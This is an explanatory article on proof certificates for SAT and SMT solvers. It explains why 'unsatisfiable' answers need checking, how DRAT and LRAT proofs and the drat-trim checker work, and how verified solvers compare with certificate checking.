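# Proof certificates for SAT and SMT solvers: trusting an opaque search by checking its output

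## Why does the answer "no solution exists" need a certificate?

A proof certificate is a file that a solver writes along with its answer so that a much simpler program can check the answer without relying on the solver. Certificates are now routine for SAT solvers and are spreading to SMT solvers. Both kinds of solver determine whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true. Engineers use them to search for faults in chips and software, and mathematicians have used them to settle problems with far too many cases to check by hand. People often hope to learn that no solution exists, because the formula describes a failure, such as a way for an outsider to read a private file. If no values make the formula true, the failure cannot happen.

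### Formulas with and without solutions

A SAT solver (the name is short for "satisfiability") works on formulas whose variables take only the values true and false. A literal is a variable, x, or its negation, ¬x. A clause joins literals with "or", written ∨, so it holds as soon as one of its literals is true. A formula in conjunctive normal form, or CNF, is a list of clauses that must all hold together. Here is one with four clauses:

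1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

Without clause 4, setting both x and y to true satisfies the formula. Clause 4 rules that out, and each of the other clauses rules out one of the three remaining assignments, so the four clauses together are unsatisfiable. Anyone can try all four assignments of two variables, but n variables have 2ⁿ assignments. Solvers now handle some formulas with millions of variables, but Fleury (2024) points out in *SAT solvers* that even the best solvers still fail on some much smaller ones.

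SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". An SMT solver accepts formulas that also involve things such as numbers, functions, strings and arrays, and it has built-in rules (the "theories") for each of these. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives an example with three statements: a = b, p(a), and not p(b). A SAT solver would treat these as unrelated and find no contradiction. An SMT solver applies the rule that equal things have equal properties, so it derives p(b) from a = b and p(a), and this contradicts the third statement.

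Customers of Amazon's cloud service write policies that control who may read which data. *Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates* (Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues, 2023) describes a "boundary" policy that allows access only to files in one private folder, and only from inside one private network. A second, more detailed policy governs the folder day to day, and it should never allow a request that the boundary policy forbids. Tests can't cover every request, because file names can be arbitrarily long. Instead, the SMT solver receives a formula describing a request that the detailed policy allows and the boundary policy forbids. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such request exists.

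When a solver answers "satisfiable", it also returns the values it found. A few lines of code can substitute them into the formula and check that every clause holds, regardless of how the solver found them. When it answers "unsatisfiable" without a certificate, it returns only that word. As Philipp notes, this leaves nothing to inspect, and it is also the answer people rely on for assurance. Substitution exposes a wrong solution, but there is no such check for a wrong "unsatisfiable", which can lead a customer to believe that a leaky policy is safe.

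Certificates only partly correct this imbalance. A satisfying assignment is always short because it has one value per variable. No known form of certificate is short for every unsatisfiable formula, where "short" means that its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. Such a form exists if and only if the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which is an open question, though most specialists expect that they are not. In practice, certificates can be very large. *Efficient Certificate Checking*, a set of slides by Pollitt, reports a 21-gigabyte certificate for one benchmark.

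### How the search leaves a trail

Modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for some variable (a "decision") and then works out what the guess forces. Whenever all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the last one must be true; repeating this step is called unit propagation. On the four clauses above, suppose the solver first guesses that x is false. Clause 1, x ∨ y, then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2, x ∨ ¬y, false. The solver traces this conflict back to its cause, the guess about x, and adds a new clause, x, to prevent the same conflict from recurring. It then withdraws its guess, and the learned clause forces x to be true. Clause 3 now forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. There is no guess left to withdraw, so the formula has no solution.

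Each learned clause follows from the clauses before it. The learned clauses in order, ending with the empty clause (which has no literals, so nothing can satisfy it), form a refutation of the formula that another program can retrace. A solver can therefore produce much of its certificate by logging its learned clauses, which adds little running time. On Pollitt's benchmark, the solver CaDiCaL took 4,770 seconds without logging and 4,801 seconds with a log in DRAT, the standard format.

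Real solvers are far more complicated than the toy run. According to Fleury, they learn thousands of clauses per second and delete most of them to save memory. Between stretches of search, they also rewrite the formula, for instance by eliminating variables. All of this code is there for speed, and a bug in any of it can remove a solution that the formula actually had.

### Wrong answers from real solvers

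Such errors do occur, and the first systematic evidence of them came from fuzzing, which means running a program on many random inputs and watching for failures. In the summer of 2009, Robert Brummayer and Armin Biere presented a fuzzer for SMT solvers. Barrett (2009) told the field's mailing list, in *New SMT debugging tools available*, that it had found so many bugs that many developers vowed never to release another version without first running the fuzzer on it.

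In *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers*, Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere (2010) tested SAT solvers from the field's competitions. They wrote three generators, one for plain random clauses and two for formulas structured more like industrial problems, and ran each solver on 10,000 formulas from each generator. Of 13 solvers from the 2007 competition, six had defects, and five of those six gave wrong answers, including PicoSAT, which had come second in the industrial category. MiraXTv3, which runs several threads at once, answered "satisfiable" on some runs and "unsatisfiable" on others for the same formula, depending on how the operating system scheduled the threads. Of 16 solvers from 2009, three crashed or returned invalid solutions, but none got the verdict wrong. Fleury later wrote that the study found nearly all SAT solvers buggy, which overstates these counts.

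However, the counts are a lower bound because of the same asymmetry as before. Brummayer and colleagues could expose a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer when another solver produced a solution that passed checking. When every solver agreed that a formula was unsatisfiable, they looked no further because they thought it very unlikely that all of them were wrong. This is a sensible way to hunt for bugs, but it would miss an error that the solvers shared.

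SMT solvers have fared worse, unsurprisingly, since they do much more. Ten years after the developers' vow, Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, ran a new fuzzer on seven mature solvers and found 29 previously unknown critical bugs, the kind that leads to unsound results. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) altered the operators in existing formulas and compared the answers of two widely used solvers, Z3 and CVC4. It found 489 bugs in the solvers' default modes alone. Many, though not all, of the bugs it found produced wrong answers, and these occurred in both solvers, although CVC4 had until then seemed very robust. Before such campaigns, nearly all known soundness bugs in SMT solvers had been found when someone's application ran into them.

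The most recent cases date from November 2026, when Philipp reported a batch of defects to the maintainers of several tools. One concerns z3 and is small enough to check by hand. Let B be a set of integers such that

- B is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3},
- 0 is in B, and
- the union of B with itself has four elements.

The set B = {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions, but z3 returns "unsat" in its default configuration. Every version Philipp tried gave this result, including a build with recent repairs to the same part of the solver.

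Another case concerns clasp, a solver for answer-set programming. The user writes rules, and clasp looks for sets of facts that satisfy them or, if asked, for the set with the lowest objective value. Claiming that a solution is optimal is also a negative claim, because it means that no better solution exists. On one small program, clasp in its default configuration reported an optimum of (1, 2). The true optimum is (1, −2), which clasp finds when the user switches on a different treatment of the rules. The same defect made clasp report "unsatisfiable" for a program with two valid answers. Philipp reported the bugs on 18 November. Within three days, the clasp maintainers had fixed both of the problems he reported to them, and the z3 maintainers had closed all three of theirs, two with a fix.

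These are corner cases. The clasp defect does not affect programs that pass through the solver's usual front end, and few z3 users need the union of a set with itself. None of the studies estimates how often a solver errs in ordinary use, and the rate may well be tiny. But a user cannot tell from an "unsatisfiable" answer alone whether it is correct, and a low average error rate offers little assurance when the question is whether a cryptographic library leaks its keys.

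### Test the solver, prove it correct, or check its answers

Testing is the easiest response and an effective way to remove bugs, but it cannot prove that none remain, as the bugs found in 2020 and 2026 show.

A more ambitious response is to prove the solver itself correct for all inputs. *Formalization of Abstract State Transition Systems for SAT* (2011) presented this as the alternative to verifying each answer separately, and argued that it would also improve understanding of why solvers work. The most advanced result is IsaSAT, which Mathias Fleury and colleagues developed in Isabelle, a proof assistant whose small kernel checks every step of a proof. IsaSAT is proved to terminate and to be right whenever it answers "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", though it may return "unknown" if a problem needs too much memory. An earlier verified solver, versat, had a guarantee only for its "unsatisfiable"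 answers.

Verified solvers are slower than unverified ones. *Verifying the DPLL Algorithm in Dafny* (2019) reports that an early version of IsaSAT was up to a hundred times slower than a state-of-the-art solver written in C. IsaSAT has improved a great deal since. In July 2021 the University of Twente (2021) announced that it had won a race of that year's EDA Challenge, the first time a verified solver had beaten unverified ones in a competition, but that race allowed only 200 seconds per problem. Fleury reports in *IsaSAT Releases* that, in his own runs on the harder problems of the 2021 SAT Competition, IsaSAT solved 137 and Kissat, which had finished second in that competition, solved 283. IsaSAT solved one more problem than the solver that had finished last. A release of IsaSAT from the following year solved 198 problems from the same set.

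Fleury sees no inherent reason for verified code to be slow. The verified solver IsaSAT lags because each technique needs its own proof before it can be added, and some of those proofs do not exist yet. In 2023 it still lacked bounded variable elimination, which nearly every competitor had. The gap is mostly due to the work of writing proofs, and it reopens whenever someone invents a new technique.

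The idea of checking each answer is older than its use in SAT solving. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed program checking, which tests each output as it comes instead of proving the program correct for all inputs. Kurt Mehlhorn and others later developed certifying algorithms, which return each answer with a witness that makes it easy to check. For example, a program might have to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that every link runs between the groups. If it succeeds, the division is the witness. If it fails, it can return a closed loop with an odd number of links, which proves that no such division exists. SAT solvers also return a witness when no solution exists, but it is much longer.

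Barbosa and colleagues give the main reasons why this approach won out. Solvers run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and their developers constantly change them to make them faster, so a proof of the solver's correctness would have to be redone after every change. A checker needs only a few thousand lines and changes only when the certificate format does, which is rare. Checking can also happen later, on another machine, without slowing down the solver. One can add that a single checker works for every solver that writes its format, including future ones.

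Certificates prevailed even though they do not offer the most assurance. Pollitt ranks five levels of trust, from running a solver up through testing, certificates and verified checkers, with a verified solver at the top. Fleury and Lammich, in *Porting IsaSAT to LLVM (and Inprocessing)*, list what certificates lack by comparison. Each formula needs a new certificate that somebody has to check, whereas a proof about the program covers all inputs. On Pollitt's benchmark, solving and checking together took 6,263 seconds by the fastest route, about 31 per cent more than solving alone, and 11,252 seconds by an older one. Certificates also do not guarantee that the solver will deliver an answer, since a solver that crashes leaves nothing to check. The checker is itself a program and may have defects.

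Existing formats also cannot express every legitimate step, so a checker can reject a certificate even when the solver's answer is correct. The main track of the SAT Competition requires certificates from all entrants, even solvers with a correctness proof, such as IsaSAT. In 2023 the checker rejected some of IsaSAT's certificates for correct answers. IsaSAT keeps the clauses that define the problem separate from those that merely follow from them, and one of its simplifications is sound only because of that separation. The DRAT format has a single list of clauses, and the step was invalid under its rules.

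## How does a DRAT proof show that a formula has no solution?

A DRAT proof is a text file in which each line adds a clause to a formula or deletes one. A checker starts from the original formula and makes these changes in order. It accepts an added clause only if the clause passes a test, which guarantees that if the formula had a solution before the addition, it still has one afterwards. The proof ends by adding the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. If every addition passes the test, the original formula has no solution.

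For the four clauses of the previous section, the whole proof takes two lines. Solvers read formulas in the DIMACS format, which writes variables as numbers, negation as a minus sign and the end of a clause as 0. The first line of the file, here `p cnf 2 4`, gives the number of variables and the number of clauses. With 1 for x and 2 for y, the clauses themselves are

```
1 2 0
1 -2 0
-1 2 0
-1 -2 0
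```

The proof is

```
1 0
0
```

The line `1 0` adds the clause x, and the line `0` adds the empty clause. Neither line includes a justification, so the checker has to find one.

### Resolution traces and the RUP test

Older certificates did include reasons, in the form of resolution steps. Resolution takes a clause containing a variable and a clause containing its negation, and combines their remaining literals into a new clause. The variable can satisfy only one of the two clauses, so one of the remaining literals must satisfy the other, and the new clause follows. Resolving x ∨ y with x ∨ ¬y gives x, resolving ¬x ∨ y with ¬x ∨ ¬y gives ¬x, and resolving x with ¬x gives the empty clause. Solvers build each learned clause by a chain of such steps. In 2003 Zhang and Malik published a checker that retraced these chains from a solver's log.

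Resolution proofs are simple to check but hard to write. Heule, Hunt and Wetzler explain in *Bridging the Gap Between Easy Generation and Efficient Verification of Unsatisfiability Proofs* that every clause needs an identifier that stays fixed for the whole run, the solver must work out the right order of the steps, and the file can take up hundreds of gigabytes. They knew of only four solvers that wrote such proofs, each in its own format.

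Memory was another obstacle to recording the clauses behind each learned clause. In *Trimming while Checking Clausal Proofs*, Heule, Hunt and Wetzler compared PicoSAT, which kept such a record, with Glucose, which logged only the learned clauses. With a limit of 900 seconds per benchmark, PicoSAT solved 81 unsatisfiable benchmarks and Glucose solved 123. With ten times as long, PicoSAT still solved only 101 of those 123, and it ran out of memory on most of the others. Part of the gap is due to PicoSAT's older search methods and lack of preprocessing, so the comparison overstates the effect of keeping the record.

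Also in 2003, Goldberg and Novikov proposed logging only the learned clauses and letting the checker test each one by unit propagation. This test is called reverse unit propagation, or RUP. To test a clause C, the checker assumes that every literal in C is false and propagates. If this makes every literal of some clause false, C passes, because no solution of the formula can make C false and so C follows from the formula.

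On the four clauses, the test goes as follows:

- **Adding x.** The checker assumes that x is false, as the solver did with its first guess. Clause 1 forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. So x passes and joins the formula.
- **Adding the empty clause.** It has no literals, so there is nothing to assume. The new clause makes x true, clause 3 forces y to be true, and clause 4 is false. The contradiction depends on no assumption, so the formula has no solution.

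The proof needs the line `1 0`. Without it, the empty clause would fail the RUP test, because all four original clauses have two literals and unit propagation needs a clause with only one to start. A clause can follow from a formula and still fail RUP, in which case the proof has to add intermediate clauses first.

Learned clauses always pass the check because of how solvers build them. At a conflict, all the literals of some clause are false. The solver starts from this clause and replaces one of its literals with the other literals of the clause that made it false, which is a resolution step. It repeats this, working back towards its guesses, and keeps the result as the learned clause. The checker assumes that every literal of the learned clause is false. This leaves only one open literal in the last clause the solver resolved with, so propagation sets it. That leaves one open literal in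 the clause resolved with just before, and so on until the original conflict recurs. The check is called "reverse" because it retraces the solver's analysis in the opposite direction.

Logging a proof takes little programming. Heule and colleagues needed about 40 new lines of code in Glucose, most of them for the simplifications it makes before the search.

### Deletion keeps checking fast

Proofs that only add clauses were slow to check. Solvers delete most of the clauses they learn, but a checker without a record of these deletions has to propagate over an ever longer list. For large proofs, checking could take ten to a hundred times as long as solving. In 2013 Heule, Hunt and Wetzler therefore introduced DRUP, a format in which a line starting with `d` deletes a clause. Heule and colleagues report that these lines at most double the size of the file and cut checking time by an order of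 magnitude on medium-to-hard benchmarks.

The checker does not test deletions, because removing a constraint cannot remove a solution. If a proof deletes a clause that a later addition depends on, that addition fails its test and the checker rejects the proof, but the deletion cannot make the checker accept a wrong answer.

Deletion lines also let a proof record several of the ways solvers simplify formulas. To eliminate a variable x, the solver resolves every clause containing x with every clause containing ¬x, then replaces the originals with the results. The proof adds the results, which pass RUP, and then deletes the originals. Some techniques, such as blocked clause elimination, only remove clauses, so the proof needs only deletion lines to record them.

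A formula may contain the same clause twice, and a deletion line removes one copy. *Two Flavors of DRAT* (Rebola-Pardo and Biere, 2019) explains that if a deletion removed every copy, the checker could lose a clause that the solver still has. Solvers often add a clause as an intermediate step and delete it soon after, and the original formula may already contain that clause. Because the checker counts copies, the solver doesn't have to search for duplicates.

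### RAT: adding clauses that do not follow

RUP admits only clauses that follow from the formula, but some solver techniques add clauses that exclude solutions. These techniques are legitimate as long as a formula that has solutions keeps at least one. DRAT, which dates from 2014, allows such additions. *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) lists the ability to express every technique in state-of-the-art solvers as one of the format's design goals.

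The weaker test is called resolution asymmetric tautology, or RAT. It uses one literal l of the new clause C, called the pivot, which is listed first on its line in the proof. For every clause D in the current formula that contains ¬l, the checker joins C with the other literals of D and applies the RUP test to the result. If all of these pass, C may be added. A clause that passes RUP directly needs no RAT test.

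An example from Heule has four variables and eight clauses:

- three with x₁, namely x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃, x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄ and x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₄,
- three with ¬x₁, namely ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄, ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃ and ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄, and
- two with neither, namely ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄ and x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬x₄.

A DRAT proof for it, leaving out deletions, adds ¬x₁, then x₂, then the empty clause. The clause ¬x₁ fails RUP. If x₁ is true, every clause that is not yet satisfied still has at least two open literals, so propagation stops at once. With ¬x₁ as the pivot, the checker turns to the three clauses that contain x₁:

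| Clause with x₁ | Assumptions | Propagation |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ | x₁, ¬x₂, x₃ | ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ forces ¬x₄; then ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄ is false |
| x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄ | x₁, ¬x₃, ¬x₄ | ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄ forces x₂; then ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃ is false |
| x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₄ | ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃ forces x₃; then ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ is false |

All three end in a contradiction, so ¬x₁ can be added to the formula. Then x₂ and the empty clause pass RUP. In *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues also give a RUP-only proof for the same formula. It adds four clauses before the empty one, instead of two.

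To see why adding a RAT clause C is safe, suppose some assignment satisfies the current formula. If it also satisfies C, there is nothing to show. Otherwise every literal of C is false, including the pivot l, so we change the value of l's variable to make l true.

1. C now holds, because l is true.
2. Every clause without ¬l still holds, because making l true can only harm clauses that contain ¬l.
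3. Let D be a clause that contains ¬l. The combination of C and the rest of D passed RUP, so it follows from the formula and held before the change. Every literal of C was false at that point, so some literal in the rest of D was true. It does not involve the changed variable, since DRAT forbids clauses that contain both a literal and its negation. D therefore still holds.

The changed assignment satisfies both the old formula and the new clause, so if the formula had a solution before the addition, it has one afterwards.

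The example shows this if we remove the clause ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄, which none of the three checks used. The formula then has exactly two solutions. Both set x₂ and x₃ to true and x₄ to false, and they differ only in x₁. Adding ¬x₁ excludes the solution in which x₁ is true, but flipping x₁ in that solution gives the other one, which remains.

RAT also lets a proof introduce new variables. Suppose a solver wants z to stand for "x₁ and x₂". It adds three clauses, each with the literal of z in first position:

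- **z ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂**, with pivot z. The variable is new, so no clause contains ¬z and there is nothing to test.
- **¬z ∨ x₁**, with pivot ¬z. Only the clause just added contains z. Joining the two gives ¬z ∨ x₁ ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂, which can never be false because it contains both x₁ and ¬x₁.
- **¬z ∨ x₂**, with pivot ¬z. The same argument works with x₂ in place of x₁.

RUP cannot justify such a definition, because the old clauses do not constrain z. Resolution combined with such definitions is called extended resolution, and DRAT generalises it.

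Bounded variable addition uses a new variable to make a formula smaller. *DRAT-trim*, the checker's home page at the University of Texas at Austin, gives an example with six clauses that pair each of x₁, x₂ and x₃ with each of x₄ and x₅ (x₁ ∨ x₄, x₁ ∨ x₅ and so on). The solver replaces them with the five clauses x₆ ∨ x₁, x₆ ∨ x₂, x₆ ∨ x₃, ¬x₆ ∨ x₄ and ¬x₆ ∨ x₅. This removes only one clause, but with ten variables on each side, 20 clauses would replace 100. The proof must add the new clauses before it deletes the old ones, because the RAT test for ¬x₆ ∨ x₄ relies on x₁ ∨ x₄, x₂ ∨ x₄ and x₃ ∨ x₄.

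Blocked clause addition and symmetry breaking also need RAT. Symmetry breaking adds clauses that rule out mirror images of the same solution, and it is laborious to log. Rebola-Pardo and Biere note that solvers use specially written procedures to generate whole stretches of proof for symmetry breaking and for reasoning about parity (whether an odd or even number of variables are true). A later rule, propagation redundancy, makes some of these proofs easier to produce.

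Most proofs use few RAT steps. Tan, Heule and Myreen observe in *Verified LRAT and LPR Proof Checking with cake_lpr* that RUP steps dominate most of the proofs that solvers produce in the SAT Competition. But without the RAT rule, a solver would have to switch off the techniques that need it whenever someone wanted a certificate.

Adding clauses to the formula can make a clause that previously passed RAT fail it, which cannot happen with RUP. For example, the clause x passes RAT if the formula is empty but fails if the formula contains ¬x. The RAT test also covers learned clauses, so a correct step like IsaSAT's can fail it. Deleting a clause can likewise determine whether a later step is valid.

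### How drat-trim checks a proof

The standard checker for DRAT is drat-trim, which Wetzler, Heule and Hunt published in 2014. It goes through the proof twice, using an idea from Goldberg and Novikov's 2003 paper.

On the forward pass, drat-trim adds the proof's clauses to the formula without checking them. It lists all literals that unit propagation forces, in the order they arise, and stops as soon as some clause has only false literals. It then marks the clauses that produced this contradiction.

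On the backward pass, drat-trim undoes the proof line by line, restoring each deleted clause and removing each added one. If a removed clause is marked, drat-trim tests it against the formula as it stood at that point and marks every clause that the test relied on. It skips the test for unmarked clauses because nothing later in the proof depended on them.

Another small formula from Heule and colleagues shows the effect. It has six clauses:

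- ¬b ∨ c
- a ∨ c
- ¬a ∨ b
- ¬a ∨ ¬b
- a ∨ ¬b
- b ∨ ¬c

The proof adds ¬b, ¬a, c and the empty clause. In its forward pass, drat-trim adds ¬b. Then ¬a ∨ b forces a to be false, and a ∨ c forces c to be true, which makes b ∨ ¬c false. This is already a contradiction, so the checker doesn't need ¬a or c. It marks ¬b and the three clauses that led to the contradiction. In its backward pass, it checks ¬b by assuming b. Then ¬a ∨ ¬b forces a to be false, which makes a ∨ ¬b false, so the checker marks these two clauses as well.

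At the end, five of the six original clauses are marked, and the sixth, ¬b ∨ c, was irrelevant. The marked clauses form an unsatisfiable core, a part of the formula that has no solution by itself. The trimmed proof contains only ¬b and the empty clause. The core is useful for finding which requirements clash, and other tools start from it to look for a smallest contradictory set. Trimming again often shrinks the result further, and Ubuntu's manual page for *drat-trim* lists an option that repeats the process until nothing changes.

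Propagation can often use any of several clauses, and drat-trim uses an unmarked one only when no marked clause forces a variable's value. Fewer clauses are therefore marked, so drat-trim has fewer to test, and both the core and the proof shrink. This usually saves time, although ordinary propagation was faster on some benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of variables.

Backward checking cannot begin until the solver has finished. It is also hard to spread over several processors because, as *Checking Unsatisfiability Proofs in Parallel* (2019) points out, a proof doesn't record which clauses depend on which.

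### The dispute over deleting unit clauses

Without deletions, the list of forced literals only grows during the forward pass, so the checker can quickly restore an earlier state on the backward pass by cutting literals off the end. Deleting a clause can force the checker to remove literals from the middle of the list. If the deleted clause was the reason y is true, the checker has to remove y and every literal that followed from it, except any that other clauses still force.

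drat-trim avoids the problem by ignoring some deletions. If a clause has one true literal and all its other literals are false, given the forced literals so far, the clause counts as a unit clause and stays in the formula. Heule describes this as a deliberate choice that makes the checker simpler and faster, and drat-trim prints a warning when it happens. But the definition of DRAT makes no such exception, so the checker and the definition disagree about which proofs are valid.

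Rebola-Pardo and Biere give examples of proofs that are valid by the definition but rejected by drat-trim, and of the reverse. Suppose that x is already a clause by itself. A proof adds w ∨ ¬x, where w is new, then deletes it and adds ¬w ∨ ¬x. These steps are valid by the definition because no clause mentions w after the deletion. But drat-trim treats w ∨ ¬x as a unit clause, since x forces w to be true, and ignores its deletion, so the addition of ¬w ∨ ¬x fails. A solver that reuses the name of a discarded variable risks this failure. In the reverse case, a proof may delete x and later rely on it. This is invalid by the definition, but drat-trim can accept it because it ignores the deletion of x.

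Neither behaviour can make the checker accept a proof for a formula that has solutions. Ignoring a deletion is equivalent to removing that line from the proof and checking the rest. If the remaining lines form a valid proof, the formula is unsatisfiable, regardless of any errors in the original file. However, the checker may reject a correct proof.

Rebola-Pardo and Biere ran drat-trim on the proofs from the 2017 SAT Competition to see how often it ignores deletions. It accepted 1,857 proofs and rejected eight. It ignored at least one deletion in 1,774 of the accepted proofs (95.5 per cent) and more than a thousand in 814 of them. Ignoring deletions can change the verdict, but these figures don't show how often it did.

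Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe, in *Complete and Efficient DRAT Proof Checking*, then built what they believed to be the first checker that follows the definition. When a deletion removes the reason for a literal, their program removes that literal and everything derived from it, then restores whatever can still be derived another way. The overhead was negligible, which considerably weakens the main argument for ignoring these deletions, that doing so is more efficient. The two readings of DRAT also disagreed fairly often on real proofs. But solver developers had been writing proofs for drat-trim, so changing the rule could cause new rejections.

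The disagreement also makes a rejection hard to interpret. When a proof fails, the developer has to work out whether the solver is wrong, the checker is wrong (drat-trim has had bugs too), or the two merely treat deletions differently. A more trustworthy checker can confirm an acceptance, but Rebola-Pardo and Biere knew of no way to confirm a rejection.

### Checking time against solving time

Checking a DRAT proof typically takes about as long as solving the formula, and sometimes much longer. Heule and colleagues measured this with drat-trim's predecessor on the 123 benchmarks that Glucose had solved. Checking took about as long as solving for the easiest 80 or so, and about twice as long for the next 25. All the proofs passed within 900 seconds, which was also the solver's time limit.

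Recent figures are similar. Bright, Keita and Stevens (2025), in *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations*, used the solver CaDiCaL to list certain pairs of 10 × 10 grids. Each grid has every symbol once in each row and column, and laying one grid over the other produces every pair of symbols exactly once. The problem split into five cases, three of which took seconds. The hardest case took 1.7 hours to solve on average and 3.2 hours to check, and the remaining case took 0.55 and 0.9 hours. The shortest proofs for these two cases were 3.6 and 1.6 gibibytes. DRAT's binary form makes files about a third the size of plain text.

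Bright and colleagues needed one addition to the format. Each time CaDiCaL found a pair of grids, their program added a clause excluding that pair so that the search would continue. Such a clause does not follow from the formula, so they used a modified version of drat-trim that accepts these clauses without checking them. The certificate then shows that no other pairs exist, provided that each added clause excludes only the intended pair.

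Most of the checking time goes into finding clauses with one open literal. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that checking a single added clause may take thousands of propagation steps. Like SAT solvers, drat-trim reduces the work by watching only two literals in each clause and revisiting the clause only when one of them becomes false. It still has to search for the relevant clauses, because a DRAT proof, unlike one in the later LRAT format, does not list them.

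## What do the hints in an LRAT proof add?

An LRAT proof numbers every clause and gives hints with each added clause, which are the numbers of the clauses that justify it. An LRAT checker can therefore look up the justifying clauses instead of searching for them, as a DRAT checker must. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues introduced the format in 2017, partly to allow fast checkers to be written inside proof assistants. They built on an earlier format, GRIT, which already had hints but could not express RAT steps.

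For the four clauses x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y, ¬x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ ¬y, the proof is

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The original clauses have the numbers 1 to 4, so the first new clause is number 5. In each line, one 0 ends the clause and another ends the hints:

| Line | New clause's number | Literals | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| `5 1 0 1 2 0` | 5 | 1 (the clause x) | clauses 1 and 2 |
| `6 0 5 3 4 0` | 6 | none (the empty clause) | clauses 5, 3 and 4 |

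To check a line, the checker assumes that every literal of the new clause is false. It then takes the hints from left to right. In each hinted clause, it crosses out the literals that are already false and counts the rest:

- If one literal remains, it must be true. The checker records this and moves on to the next hint.
- If none remains, there is a contradiction. The checker accepts the new clause and stores it under its number.
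- If two or more remain, the checker rejects the proof.

The propagations are the same as in the earlier RUP tests of these clauses, but the checker reads from the hints which clause to use next. For line 5, one literal remains in clause 1 and none in clause 2. For line 6, one remains in clause 5, one in clause 3 and none in clause 4, which completes the proof.

The order of the hints matters. The line `6 0 3 5 4 0` lists the same three clauses but fails, because clause 3 has two open literals when the checker reaches it. A bad hint can make the checker reject a correct step but not accept a wrong one, because the checker carries out each propagation itself.

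Deletion lines also identify clauses by number. After clause 5, the line `5 d 1 2 0` deletes clauses 1 and 2, which no later hint uses. (The 5 at the start only marks the line's place in the proof.) LRAT avoids two complications of deletion in DRAT. If a formula contains the same clause twice, each copy has its own number, so the deletion line specifies which one to delete. The checker also starts each line with no forced literals, so it has none to withdraw when a unit clause is deleted.

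### Hints for RAT steps

A RAT step needs a separate propagation for every clause that contains the negated pivot. Take the eight-clause example from the previous section and number its clauses in the order listed there, so that clauses 1 to 3 contain x₁ and clauses 4 to 6 contain ¬x₁. The line that adds ¬x₁ is

```
9 -1 0 -1 6 4 -2 4 5 -3 5 6 0
```

The first -1 is the literal ¬x₁. Three groups of hints follow the 0, each starting with a negative number that refers to a clause containing x₁. The group `-1 6 4` deals with clause 1, and its positive numbers refer to the two clauses used in the earlier check. Clause 6 makes x₄ false, and then no literals remain in clause 4. The other two groups deal with clauses 2 and 3 in the same way.

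Here the hints don't remove all the searching, because a proof could leave out one of the clauses that contain x₁, and the checker has to scan the whole formula to make sure none is missing. The time for a RUP step depends mainly on the length of its hints and hardly on the size of the formula, but the time for a RAT step grows with the number of clauses. If every line were a RAT step, a proof twice as long would take roughly four times as long to check.

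In practice RAT steps are rare. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues tested the format on 225 proofs from CryptoMiniSat, the only solver in the 2016 competition that gave them a fair number of RAT steps in most proofs. Even in these proofs, RAT steps made up less than 1 per cent of the 381 million lines. *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL* (Pollitt, Fleury and Biere, 2023) reports that no top solver of the previous two years had used RAT steps. Many newer tools therefore support only LRUP, the part of LRAT without RAT steps.

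### Converting a DRAT proof or writing hints directly

The first LRAT proofs came from drat-trim. On its backward pass, drat-trim has to find the clauses that justify each marked clause, and Cruz-Filipe and colleagues extended it to write these clauses out as hints. Solvers could go on writing DRAT, and nobody had to trust the conversion, because the LRAT checker rejects the result if drat-trim makes a mistake. One LRAT checker did reject 11 of the 225 converted proofs, and inspection by hand confirmed that the smallest of these was invalid.

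Conversion does not save much time overall, because drat-trim still does all the searching that makes DRAT slow to check. The solver could write the hints itself, since it has already found the clauses that each step uses. In 2017 Cruz-Filipe and colleagues expected this to take too much time and memory and to require complicated code. Seulkee Baek, Mario Carneiro and Marijn Heule later proposed a compromise, FRAT, in which the solver writes hints for most steps and a separate program fills in the rest.

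Pollitt and colleagues then extended CaDiCaL to write hints for everything it does. Learned clauses were the easy part, since the solver just records the number of each clause it resolves during conflict analysis and writes the list in reverse. In the toy run, clause 2 became false after clause 1 forced y, so the solver resolved clause 2 with clause 1 and wrote the hints `1 2`.

Simplifications took more work. If a formula contains ¬a ∨ b, ¬b ∨ c and ¬c ∨ a, then a, b and c are equivalent, so the solver may replace b with a everywhere and turn b ∨ d into a ∨ d. In DRAT it just adds the new clause and deletes the old one, but in LRAT it also has to trace the link between a and b and list ¬c ∨ a, ¬b ∨ c and b ∨ d as hints. It has to do this for every clause it changes. The whole project took about two months, but the hints took only two weeks of that because the team had first built a checker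 into the solver that caught mistakes as they occurred.

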